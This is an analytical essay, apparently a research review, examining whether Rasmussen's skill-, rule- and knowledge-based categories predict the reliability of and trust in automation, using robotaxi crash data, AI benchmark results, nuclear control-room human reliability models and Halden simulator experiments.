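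The categories are still usable if each task is described in enough detail. "Choosing a landing site" is too vague to label, but "choosing a landing site at low altitude, by an airline crew with no planner and no checklist that fits" is fairly clearly knowledge-based. Several raters should label each task independently, and they need to know the goals and experience of the people doing it. Analysts in nuclear safety studies face the same difficulty when they choose a level for each task.

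### Classifying failures of people and machines together

van Paassen and colleagues avoid part of the problem by classifying how automation lets its users down, instead of the level at which a user was working. They draw the machine's functions beside the person's, with continuous control (an autopilot, for example) as the machine's skill and condition checks like those in MCAS as its rules. They then ask how the combination can leave people without a real chance to control the outcome, and arrive at four classes of failure.

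A basic failure is an equipment breakdown, such as a dead sensor, a broken motor or a loss of electrical power. Van Paassen and colleagues compare it to a skill-based error, in which a person attempts an action but fails.

In a design failure, equipment works as designed but produces a result that its users, or even its designers, did not want, often because the designers did not foresee the situation. In January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) failed on a Boeing 737 MAX, and the cabin lost pressure. The cockpit door opened automatically, as intended, but then slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it.

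Coordination failures occur when people cannot properly observe, understand or control the automation. In phantom braking, for example, a partly automated car brakes for an obstacle that is not there. The driver is supposed to step in when the automation goes wrong, but has no quick way to override the brakes.

A systemic failure arises from how several automated functions interact with one another and with their users. In 2009 a Turkish Airlines aircraft was approaching Amsterdam when its automatic throttle wrongly switched to the mode for the last moments of a landing and reduced power. The autopilot, a separate system, kept the aircraft on its flight path, and the aircraft slowed until it stalled.

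An investigator can often identify these failures from design documents and flight recordings, without guessing whether the pilot was acting from habit, from a rule or from reasoning. But the classes overlap, and raters might well disagree about how to classify some cases. Phantom braking often starts with a bad sensor or with software that misreads a camera image. The MCAS crashes involved a faulty sensor, a design that did not allow for that fault, and many alarms that divided the pilots' attention.

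Van Paassen and colleagues worked through known accidents, but did not ask independent raters to apply the scheme or compare designers who used it with designers who did not. They say only that they expect the scheme to help designers.

The four classes also describe failures that have already happened or that a designer has already imagined, so they cannot replace the task category for predicting reliability. Van Paassen and colleagues instead judge which jobs suit automation by how far the surroundings are closed off from outside events. An elevator moves in a shaft that is kept clear and opens its doors only at certain floors, so engineers can specify almost everything it will encounter. A car in street traffic meets people and vehicles whose behaviour nobody can fully specify. Unlike the three levels, how closed the surroundings are can be judged without knowing who is doing the job or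 how much practice they have had.

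## Are decision aids less reliable on knowledge-based tasks?

In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014), Mary Cummings, an engineer then at Duke University and MIT, argued that decision aids are less reliable on knowledge-based tasks. She wanted to help engineers decide which parts of a job to automate. She had spent more than a decade trying to get engineering students to think about the human operator early in a design, and found that a diagram with Rasmussen's levels and a second axis for uncertainty worked best. The article is an opinion piece. Cummings reasons from how people and machines work and gives examples, but she did not test her ranking of the levels in an experiment.

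### How Cummings ranks the levels

Cummings calls a situation uncertain when nobody can determine it precisely, often because information is missing or poor. The uncertainty can come from the surroundings, such as birds near an airport, or from within the system, such as a failing sensor. She expects uncertainty to be highest in knowledge-based tasks, and computers to lose their advantage over people as tasks move from skill-based to rule-based to knowledge-based.

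She considers skill-based tasks the best candidates for automation. Keeping an aircraft on its heading means comparing its actual heading with the intended one and correcting the difference, and control engineers build machines to do this. An autopilot can do it for hours, while people struggle to sustain their attention for more than 20 or 30 minutes and their muscles take about half a second to respond.

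This ranking depends on good sensors. Gyroscopes and satellite navigation give an autopilot more information about the aircraft's state than a pilot can get by feel, but in 2014 cameras gave a computer much less information about a street than a driver could get by looking. A car could park itself but could hardly follow a traffic officer's gestures. Surgeons still guided surgical robots by hand because the robots could not sense well enough to correct their own movements.

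Cummings calls rule-based tasks possible candidates for automation, provided that the rules are well established and tested. In her example of path planning, a computer given a start, a destination and the rules of traffic will usually find the quickest route. But if it has no data on an accident or a storm along the way, that route may be slow or impossible. She calls such algorithms brittle because they include only the variables that their designers thought important and could quantify. A computer can also carry out the wrong procedure flawlessly if a sensor gives it false data, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX.

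Cummings recommended that in knowledge-based work, computers organise and filter data and leave the judgement to people. One of her examples was medical diagnosis. IBM was then preparing its Watson system to help doctors and nurses with diagnoses, but Cummings thought Watson searched large databases and matched patterns rather than reasoning from knowledge. She doubted that a system trained on labelled examples could recognise something it had never seen, and she considered knowledge-based reasoning beyond computers "for now".

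She also added a fourth level, expertise, which people gain by using their knowledge in very different conditions. A pilot who has flown thousands of hours without a failure is less of an expert than one who has dealt with many failures in the same number of hours. She considers human reasoning superior at this level, with the computer as a teammate.

Cummings (2018), in *Informing Autonomous System Design*, again related the three levels to expertise and uncertainty. The National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018) records a talk in which she ranked the levels in the same order. She said that skills can be straightforward to automate with good sensors, and that each higher level is harder, especially under high uncertainty. She expected robots to take over the lower levels and push people towards the upper ones.

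A task's level and its uncertainty usually rise together in this account, so either could explain a failure on a knowledge-based task. Cases where only one is high are more informative, such as a hard reasoning problem with all the facts supplied, or a practised skill in unpredictable surroundings. Cummings mentions one such case, chess, which she describes as an environment of low uncertainty, particularly for a computer that can search through the possible moves.

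### Three levels in a cruise control

Eleven years before Cummings's article, Goodrich and Boer (2003), in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, applied Rasmussen's levels to the design of adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed on an open road and slows the car to keep its distance from a vehicle ahead. They described the driver's mind as a set of mental models, each linking what the driver perceives and the actions available to consequences ranked by preference. In their account, the driver uses skill-level models to control the car, rule-level models to monitor whether the current skill still suits the situation, and knowledge-level models to supervise.

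The skills include regulating speed, regulating the time gap to the car ahead, and braking. To determine when the driver must switch between them, Goodrich and Boer scored every action in every situation on "accuracy" and "liability". Accuracy measures how well the result meets the driver's standard, and liability measures what the action exposes the driver to. An action is acceptable while its accuracy outweighs its liability, and experiments determine how strict this comparison should be. For example, holding 100 km/h on an empty road scores well, but if traffic ahead slows down, the liability rises sharply and the driver has to brake. Other switches are optional, as when a driver tires of following a lorry and decides to overtake.

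Goodrich and Boer modelled the automation on the driver's own way of switching, so that drivers could predict what it would do and recognise its limits. They left the knowledge level to future research, saying that it mattered more for decision aids than for cruise control. Their design therefore does not compare aids at all three levels, but it does identify keeping a safe distance from the car in front as a skill that can be tested with later road data.

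### Crashes of driverless cars

A robotaxi performs that skill in ordinary street traffic. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same areas of four US cities between 2021 and 2024. A fair comparison is difficult because companies had to report even trivial contact, while people often fail to report real crashes. The researchers therefore read accounts of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. About 22% met or might have met that standard.

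Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles, over about 50 million driverless miles. The cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. This figure is the closest to a test of skill, since avoiding these crashes depends heavily on keeping a distance and braking in time. Streetsblog (2026) reports that the cars also had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

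The advantage varied between cities. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports a crash rate 76% below human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, though the sample was small. The results cover one company's cars, which did not use freeways in those years, and rest partly on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report. However, Waymo itself reported a similar figure, 82% fewer injury crashes, in September 2026, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

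This is good evidence that a machine can beat people at a skill that depends on seeing a busy street, which Cummings thought in 2014 was very hard for computers. It is weaker evidence about the order of the levels, because driving also involves following rules and dealing with surprises, and a crash rate combines all three. The company also chooses where and in what weather its cars operate, so they avoid some of the uncertainty that human drivers have to face.

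Brittleness still appears when the surroundings change. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because its cars could not handle floods. Cummings had named standing water on roads as a weakness of car sensors twelve years earlier. Teoh and colleagues recall a worse failure by another company, Cruise. A different vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged them. Automated cars can have a low average crash rate and still fail badly in rare situations.

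### Physics problems and hospital patients

Recent results in physics are harder to reconcile with the ranking. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Without AI, a leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring fields would need considerably longer. The researchers gave the problems, without hints, to five AI agents, each a language model that could search the literature and run code.

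The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 a problem. The others got 46, 34, 27 and 21. Chandra and colleagues first marked several more of the best agent's answers wrong, but when they checked with the experts, the mistakes turned out to be in the experts' solutions. They ran each agent only once, so small differences in these scores mean little. Even so, a score of 49 is hard to reconcile with the view that computers can't do knowledge-based reasoning.

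The problems may not really have been knowledge-based, which would be one defence of the ranking. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist extends a known result with known techniques. That may be close to following a procedure for the person who did the original calculation, but nearly everyone else has no stored procedure that fits. One problem asked for the four-dimensional version of a result that a published paper had derived for a type of black hole in five dimensions. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, which in Rasmussen's terms is applying a familiar rule where it no longer holds. The two strongest agents adapted the equations and got the right answer, so they did at least part of what knowledge-based behaviour requires.

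The agents did only part of the task, because the experts who wrote the question had already set the goal and described the situation. Flight 1549's captain had to do both himself. Chandra and colleagues say that in their experience agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a simpler related problem when the first proves too hard, though they cannot quantify this.

They also graded only final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, includes 43 problems that change the conditions of a published result and require the agent to derive what follows. *PHYRD* points out that a matching number does not prove that an argument is valid, and it reports failures including missing arguments, mistakes in theoretical structure and algebra errors. A physicist who needs the derivation may therefore judge an agent's reliability differently from one who needs only the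 number.

Hospitals test decision aids under much less tidy conditions than written problems do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate when the company validated it, but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Cummings would have expected this brittleness in an aid for medical judgement. But the tool is older and far simpler than the agents in the physics study, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to uncertainty.

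### Where seeing is the hard part

If a task's level determined how well machines did it, they should easily answer questions that people answer at a glance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers built the questions from ones that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and kept a group of questions only if at least three out of four people could answer its original question.

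The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, most often because a model misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. However, 58% of the questions included an image, so evenly spread errors would have put more than half of the mistakes on those questions anyway. Success rates within each kind of question are more informative. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four variants and measured how often a model got every variant right on four tries each. The nine best models did this for 83% to 98% of the sets in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but for only 62% to 90% of those in vision.

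Models tended to be less accurate in the subcategories where people were more accurate (the correlation was −0.64 across 19 subcategories). People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest subcategories for people and among the hardest for models.

More thinking time hardly improved the models' performance on vision tasks. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high reasoning effort, its score on the groups of mathematical questions rose from 55% to 98%, but its vision score rose only from 67% to 70%. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, reports a similar result for some errors. When models worked through the tasks in many steps, they misidentified people and objects less often (147 times instead of 181), but they mistook things that overlap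 in a picture for things that line up in space about as often as before (101 times instead of 102).

Cummings had focused on this weakness in her 2018 talk. She showed that a few pieces of tape could make a computer read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and concluded that machine vision was too brittle to certify for safety-critical systems. Her condition that sensors must be reliable therefore explains the results in *Humanity's First Exam* better than her order of levels does. The tasks also fit Rasmussen's categories only loosely. Kelly and colleagues did not use the categories, and counting mugs, unlike steering, is not a practised movement under continuous control.

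Machines sometimes interpret images better than people do. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared people and models on questions about images. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 28 questions that people usually got right, but it and every other model tested correctly answered at least 32 that people usually missed. So "perception" is probably still too broad a category to predict reliability well.

Some errors in *Humanity's First Exam* had little to do with seeing. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the one the researchers had altered. In RAND's *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (2026), William Marcellino calls language models brittle and says they are built to find patterns. That would explain why a model might give a familiar answer, though the best physics agents show that such systems can also detect when a familiar method needs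 changing.

### How uneven one kind of work can be

Reliability can vary just as much within one profession. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of staff-assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model. But Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, when a finished model answers users.

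Monitoring a run and writing inference code can each call for rules or for reasoning. The figures would fit the usual ordering if we called monitoring rule-based and writing inference code knowledge-based, but we would be choosing those labels after seeing the results. The success rates also depend on which tasks staff delegate. If they delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, the rates could stay flat.

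### Do uncertainty, sensing and checking predict more?

Five of these results appear below with three features that might explain them. The labels are rough and were assigned after the results were known, so they can only suggest an explanation.

| Task | Category for a person | Uncertainty | What the machine must sense | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping clear of the car ahead | Skill | Moderate | A moving street | 91% fewer rear-end collisions than human drivers |
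| Counting objects in a picture | Skill or rule | Low | One image | Among the hardest subjects for models |
| Calculating a result in physics | Mostly knowledge | Low | Almost nothing beyond text | 49 of 50 correct for the best agent |
| Predicting sepsis | Rule or knowledge | High | A patient's condition, through records | Two-thirds of cases missed |
| Writing complex inference code | Rule or knowledge | Moderate | Almost nothing beyond text | About 25% success |

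Task category predicts reliability poorly here, since the best agent did very well at calculations that demand an expert's reasoning while many models made mistakes with pictures. Uncertainty better separates the physics problems from the hospital patients, but it cannot explain the counting errors, because the picture contains everything needed for the answer. Sensing can explain those errors but not the failures in inference code, where there is little to see. None of these studies changed one feature while holding the others constant, so it would be premature to rank category, uncertainty and sensing.

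Cummings could reply that the physics results fit her framework because a complete written problem leaves little uncertainty. She gave much the same answer about Watson in 2014. The reply is reasonable, but it implies that uncertainty predicts reliability and that the task category adds little. Defenders of the framework could also dismiss any counterexample by calling a task uncertain until a machine succeeds at it and certain afterwards. To prevent this, researchers would have to rate both uncertainty and task category before testing the machine.

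Reliability may also depend on whether anyone can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Verifiable tasks have answers that someone can test, such as a number or a working program, while open-ended tasks, such as choosing a good research question, do not. A plausible reason for the gap is that developers can train a model by trial and error on a huge number of problems when a program can mark the answers.

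Checking can also make an aid more useful after its training is over. Suppose an aid finds a sound plan 60% of the time and its errors are independent. If it makes three attempts, at least one will be sound 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³), and a user who can recognise a sound plan can pick it out. A user who cannot tell which plans are sound will still end up with a sound one only 60% of the time, however many attempts the aid makes.

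Decision aids often repeat their errors when they try the same question again. On a single try, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered 69% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly. If its errors had been random and equally likely on every question, four tries would have included a correct answer about 99% of the time. They did so only 84% of the time, because the model kept failing the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, gained almost nothing from extra tries (97.9% instead of 97.8%). So although checking catches an aid's mistakes, asking the same aid again may not correct them.

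The evidence for the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe is also lopsided. Chandra and colleagues accepted only problems with verifiable answers, and Kelly and colleagues wrote questions that a grader could mark against a reference. Neither group could measure how well machines do when people disagree about what counts as a good answer. The inference code complicates this further, because engineers can easily check it by running and timing it, yet the agents usually failed at it.

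A better test would change one feature of a task at a time. Researchers could give an agent the same physics problem once with complete data and once with a faulty measurement, which would raise the uncertainty but leave the theory unchanged. They could also ask the same counting question about a photograph and about a written list of what it shows, since the list would remove the need to see. If raters categorised each version in advance, the results would show whether the category predicts anything that the other features do not.

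## Does the category predict how often people fail at a task?

The landing planner example showed that an aid is worth following only where it is right more often than its user would be alone. So even if aids fail more often on knowledge-based tasks than on other tasks, people may have good reason to rely on them there, provided that people working alone would fail more often than the aids. In practice, people weigh the aid against their confidence in themselves, which may not match how often they fail.

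Nuclear safety analysts estimate the risk of an accident by combining the chances that pumps, valves and people will fail, and people account for much of the risk. Boring and Gertman (2016), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, quote a 1994 handbook in which human error was a root cause of 65–85% of incidents in the commercial nuclear industry. Analysts can count how often a pump breaks down, but severe accidents are too rare to show how often crews fail in them. In 1984, a group of engineers used Rasmussen's categories to estimate this instead.

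### A curve for each category

G. W. Hannaman, A. J. Spurgin and Y. D. Lukic developed the Human Cognitive Reliability model, or HCR, for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for US power companies. The model gives the probability that a control-room crew has still not responded at time t after an event:

P(t) = exp(−[((t/T) − C)/A]^B)

T is the median response time, by which half of all crews have responded. The constants A, B and C depend on whether the task is skill-, rule- or knowledge-based. The model assumes that nobody responds before C times the median. A stretches the curve after that initial delay, and B shapes its tail, so that more crews respond very late when B is smaller.

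| Category | A | B | C | No response by twice the median | No response by four times the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.407 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.8% | 0.0004% |
| Rule | 0.601 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 11.8% | 0.9% |
| Knowledge | 0.791 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 18.9% | 3.7% |

As a check on the constants, half of the crews should have responded when t equals T, whatever the category, and all three sets of constants do give 50%.

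Suppose a crew has twice the median time to carry out a rule-based task. Then (2 − 0.6)/0.601 is about 2.33, raising this to the power 0.9 gives 2.14, and exp(−2.14) is 0.118, so about 12% of crews would run out of time. This compares with 2% on a skill-based task and 19% on a knowledge-based one.

This order matches the usual prediction. But the formula divides the available time by the median, so the category affects only how widely crews' times are spread around the median, not how long the task takes. A knowledge-based task can therefore be safer than a skill-based one if the crew has plenty of time. For example, if a skill-based task has a median of 20 seconds and the crew has 25 seconds, the model predicts that 24% of crews will be too late. If a knowledge-based task has a median of ten minutes and the crew has an hour, the model predicts that only 0.9% will be too late.

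The model also covers only failures to respond in time. A crew that promptly closes the wrong valve counts as having responded, so analysts have to estimate the chance of a wrong action separately.

Analysts multiply the median time by three factors, which account for the crew's experience, the level of stress and the quality of the controls and displays. An expert crew's median is 22% shorter than an average crew's, and a novice crew's is 44% longer. A potential emergency adds 28% and a grave one 44%, but a quiet shift on which the crew is barely paying attention also adds 28%. An excellent interface cuts the median by 22%, while a fair one adds 44%, a poor one 78% and an extremely poor one 92%.

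The adjustments can affect the failure rate more than the category does. In the rule-based example above, with a median of five minutes and ten minutes available, 12% of crews run out of time. With a poor interface, the median rises to 8.9 minutes and 41% of crews run out of time, more than twice the figure for a knowledge-based task with the same five-minute median and a good interface.

### Testing the curves on real crews

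EPRI tested the model in the 1980s in the Operator Reliability Experiments. Researchers timed several crews at each of eight plants as they dealt with simulated accidents (Boring, Shirley and colleagues, 2014, *Simulation and Non-Simulation Based Human Reliability Analysis Approaches*). The four plants with pressurised-water reactors used 14 different scenarios between them, and the four with boiling-water reactors used 16. Some scenarios were repeated at more than one plant.

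Worledge, Joksimovich and Spurgin (1988), in *Interim results and conclusions of the EPRI operator reliability experiments program*, reported that the model's basic hypotheses were "partially valid" and that more work was needed. This was not a hostile verdict, since Spurgin had helped to develop the model.

HCR/ORE, the method that came out of the experiments, sorted actions by the timing of the response relative to a cue, such as an alarm or a reading. It no longer gave each of Rasmussen's categories its own curve. The researchers defined five types, labelled CP1 to CP5, and calculated the typical spread of response times for three of them.

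| Type | When the crew has to respond | Average sigma, boiling-water / pressurised-water | No response by twice the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP1 | After an alarm or a changed reading shows that the plant's state has changed | 0.70 / 0.57 | 16% / 11% |
| CP2 | Once a reading passes a limit, or clearly will, such as starting to remove heat when a temperature exceeds 95 °F | 0.58 / 0.38 | 12% / 3% |
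| CP3 | After a first cue but before a reading becomes critical, such as starting a backup shutdown system before a temperature reaches 110 °F | 0.75 / 0.77 | 18% / 18% |

Sigma measures the spread of response times on a logarithmic scale. With a sigma of 0.7, about two-thirds of crews take between half and twice the median time. The last column assumes the times follow a lognormal curve, as they do in HCR/ORE.

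The choice of scenarios probably explains much of the change. The researchers concentrated on what crews do after an accident has begun, when crews have written procedures to follow. Most of those actions are rule-based in Rasmussen's terms, so nearly all the data would have fallen into one group. The new types split that group into smaller ones. They are also easier to apply, because an analyst can often work out when a response is due from the procedures and plant design, without guessing what the operators are thinking.

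In these results, between 3% and 18% of crews had not responded by twice the median response time, depending on the type of cue and the reactor. In the original model, this share ranges from 2% to 19% across skill-, rule- and knowledge-based tasks. Actions within one category, nearly all of which followed written procedures, therefore varied almost as much as the model predicted for all three categories.

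The new types do not separate tasks cleanly either. For CP2 actions at pressurised-water plants, the estimated range of sigma was from 0.07, where almost every crew takes about the same time, to 0.69, which is close to the average for CP1 at boiling-water plants. Median times for isolating a leaking steam generator also varied, from 220 to 1,021 seconds, with an average of 500.

The experiments provide much less evidence about the other two categories. CP5 covers keeping a reading within limits, such as the water level in a steam generator, which is close to Rasmussen's idea of skill. However, it was not one of the three types for which the researchers calculated a typical spread. Crews also have little need to reason from knowledge when a scenario has a suitable procedure.

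People can also fail at a task that has a written procedure. Moieni, Spurgin and Singh (1994), in *Advances in human reliability analysis methodology. Part II*, describe software developed to check the HCR model during the experiments. It recorded what crews did in simulators and when. At one plant, at least 14 crews failed to restore the main water supply to the steam generators because the procedure contained an error. The company corrected the procedure and reviewed its logic. An analyst could have correctly classified the task as rule-based and still had no reason to expect so many failures.

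### Who chooses the label?

HCR/ORE is still in use. Kancev and Hausherr (2025) compared it with an older method while developing a new risk model for the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland, where they work. Rasmussen's labels also remained in use in safety analysis. EPRI's HRA Calculator, a program that combines several methods, is meant to help different analysts reach consistent results from similar information. Kohlhepp (2005), in *Evaluation of the Use of Engineering Judgments*, surveyed experts and reviewed the human reliability analysis for the Comanche Peak plant in Texas to find out how much the program's users still had to decide for themselves. Kohlhepp identified thirteen areas of judgement, including stress, timing, training and whether to call an action skill-, rule- or knowledge-based.

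In the original HCR model, the choice of category can greatly change the estimated probability of failure. If a crew has twice the median time, relabelling a task from skill-based to rule-based multiplies the estimate by 6.6. If it has four times the median, the same change multiplies the estimate by almost 2,000, from about 1 in 225,000 to nearly 1 in 100. Relabelling the task again, from rule-based to knowledge-based, multiplies it by only about four. Rasmussen thought that the line between skill and rule was not sharp, so analysts may find it hard to make the distinction that affects the model's estimates most.

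A simulator study of ordinary size also could not settle which label was right. Suppose 14 crews attempt a task, each allowed twice the median response time. All 14 would respond in time in about 78% of such studies if the skill-based curve is correct, and in about 17% if the rule-based curve is correct. A perfect record would therefore favour the skill-based curve but be far from proving it.

### One accident, two versions

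*The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes a more direct test of how much the details of a task matter. Fourteen crews of licensed operators from one plant each faced basic and complex versions of two kinds of accident in a full-scale control-room simulator at Halden in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts used various methods to predict how the crews would do, without seeing the results.

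One accident was a burst tube in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor flows through thin tubes and boils clean water around them. When a tube bursts, radioactive water leaks into the clean side, and the crew has to find and isolate the leaking generator. In the basic version, radiation readings helped the crew identify the problem. In the complex version, a steam pipe broke just before the tube burst, and the crew had no radiation readings on the clean side.

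The other accident was a total loss of the water supply to the steam generators. If the generators boil dry, the reactor loses its normal cooling. The crew can then resort to "bleed and feed", which means releasing hot water from the reactor's own cooling circuit and pumping in fresh water. Under the procedure, the crew should start when the pressure in that circuit gets too high or the level in two of the three generators falls below 12%. In the complex version, two of the three level gauges were faulty and never showed less than 12%. Because of simulator problems, the researchers could analyse only ten crews in this accident.

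| Action | Crews that failed, basic version | Crews that failed, complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the leaking steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor circuit quickly | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the pressure in the reactor circuit quickly | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators run dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

"Failed" here mostly means "took too long". Every crew eventually isolated the leaking generator in both versions. All seven crews that were late to start bleed and feed started it within another 25 minutes. That was soon enough to prevent core damage by the study's definition, although one crew had only about a minute left. This fits the HCR model's assumption that more time can make up for difficulty.

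Extra complications did not make every action harder. In the basic version, the procedure told crews to release steam at the maximum rate to cool the reactor, and four crews triggered an automatic system that closed the steam lines when they did this. In the complex version, the steam lines were already closed, so crews could not make that mistake.

The largest difference between crews came from a single indicator. After the crews had lowered the pressure in the complex version of the tube accident, a relief valve stuck slightly open, and they had five minutes to close a second valve that would block the leak. All seven crews whose indicator correctly showed the relief valve as open closed the second valve, but none of the seven whose indicator showed it as closed did. The fault, the remedy and the time limit were the same for both groups. Boring and Gertman list a similar problem among the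 causes of the Three Mile Island accident, where the indicator lights for a relief valve did not show its true position.

### Did the category stay the same?

In these results, failure rates vary greatly within a category if we label tasks by name. Isolating a leaking generator is a trained emergency action with a written procedure, so most analysts would call it rule-based. Between 7% and 50% of crews failed at it, depending on the version of the task.

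A defender of Rasmussen's framework could reply that the complex versions changed the task's category. With the radiation readings gone, most crews found the right procedure by noticing the rising water level in one generator and working out what it meant, rather than by following the steps meant to lead them there. The two faulty gauges left crews waiting for a condition that could never be met. To realize this, they had to ask why two generators would stop emptying while the third kept losing water. In Rasmussen's terms, they had to treat the reading as a symbol rather than a sign.

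This is a fair reply, and on that reading the study supports the link between category and failure, because crews did much worse once they had to reason. But the label would add little, because an analyst would have to know about the broken pipe or the faulty gauges to choose the right one, and would therefore already know what made the task hard.

The NRC reports that crews had to keep making decisions as they worked through the emergency procedures, but analysts often assumed the procedures would keep crews on a predictable path and so paid attention only to the initial diagnosis. Analysts who overlooked the later decisions tended to underestimate the chance of failure, and estimates for the same action varied significantly between methods. Bye (2018), in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data, Halden Reactor Project Lessons Learned*, adds that teams that missed the difficult steps got the estimates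 wrong whichever method they used.

The study cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of everything else that changed. In the accident with the faulty gauges, crews were also trying to restore the water supply by another route, which the researchers had made impossible. The NRC concludes that nobody can tell whether this distraction or the gauges did more harm. The crews had three members, fewer than at their own plant, and practised bleed and feed only once every six years. Bye recalls that the researchers had expected to find the causes of failure easily, but usually found that several factors had contributed. Better training, for example, might have made up for a poor procedure.

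The small differences in the table also mean little. Bye notes that when all 14 crews succeed, the true chance of failure could be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The evidence is much stronger where at least half of the crews failed.

Differences between crews seem to have mattered more in unusual situations. Bye describes another Halden experiment in which researchers rated how well crews thought together, for instance whether they consulted one another and looked beyond the procedure. Highly rated crews diagnosed complex accidents faster, but did no better in the standard accidents that crews normally train for. An average failure rate for knowledge-based tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how a particular crew will perform.

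### What failure rates leave out about trust

The failure rates do show when an aid could help. Suppose an aid identifies the leaking generator in time in 80% of cases in both versions of the accident. It would do worse than the crews in the basic version, where 93% succeeded, and much better in the complex version, where 50% did. A crew that knew these rates should rely on the aid more in the complex version, even though the aid is no more reliable there. This could hold even if the aid were somewhat less reliable in the complex version.

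But the Halden researchers measured what crews did, not how much they trusted an aid. Even the crews' response to the faulty gauges is a poor measure of trust, because a crew could respond late when someone in it doubted the readings. This happened in two of the seven crews that started bleed and feed too late. In one, the supervisor knew the levels were suspect, and in the other, the operators had doubts but the supervisor disagreed. Both crews kept trying to restore the water supply.

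Success is just as ambiguous. Only one of the three crews that started in time did so because an operator had realised that the gauges were wrong. The other two had unintentionally raised the pressure in the reactor circuit, which met the procedure's other condition for starting, so they never had to decide whether to believe the gauges.

Comparisons between people and aids also have to account for failures they share. A simple aid that applied the 12% rule to the same gauges would never have recommended bleed and feed based on the water levels. It would have been wrong when most crews needed help, so the crews' high failure rate would have been no reason to follow it. An aid that compared the three generators over time might have detected that two of the readings made no sense.

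## Does trust in an aid change with the kind of task?

No published experiment appears to have compared people's trust in aids for skill-, rule- and knowledge-based tasks. Researchers who still work with Rasmussen's levels, such as van Paassen and colleagues, have used them to classify automation failures. Evidence on whether the levels predict trust is therefore indirect. It comes from experiments that sorted tasks as objective or subjective, analytical or social, easy or hard, or by the kind of technology involved. None of these distinctions matches Rasmussen's levels, so it takes some interpretation to tell whether a result supports a link between the levels and trust.

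Some of these experiments measure stated trust and others measure reliance, and the two can differ. *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018), a survey of how machines can influence trust, cites an experiment in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise the trust people reported without a matching change in their behaviour.

### Objective and subjective tasks

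The best-known evidence that trust depends on the task comes from marketing research. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) reports four laboratory studies with over 1,400 people and two field studies with over 56,000. It defines a task as objective if it involves measurable facts, and subjective if it is open to interpretation and depends more on opinion or intuition. *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), their summary for managers, reports that people considered algorithms better than human experts at analysing data or giving directions, but worse at hiring employees or recommending romantic partners.

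They also tested this with Facebook advertisements. For dating advice, 2.1% of people clicked when the ad offered a human adviser and 0.5% when it offered an algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%. A click is an action, so it is better evidence about behaviour than a questionnaire answer, but it shows only interest in an adviser, not whether people would follow the advice. Facebook's software also helps choose who sees each ad, so the audiences may have differed.

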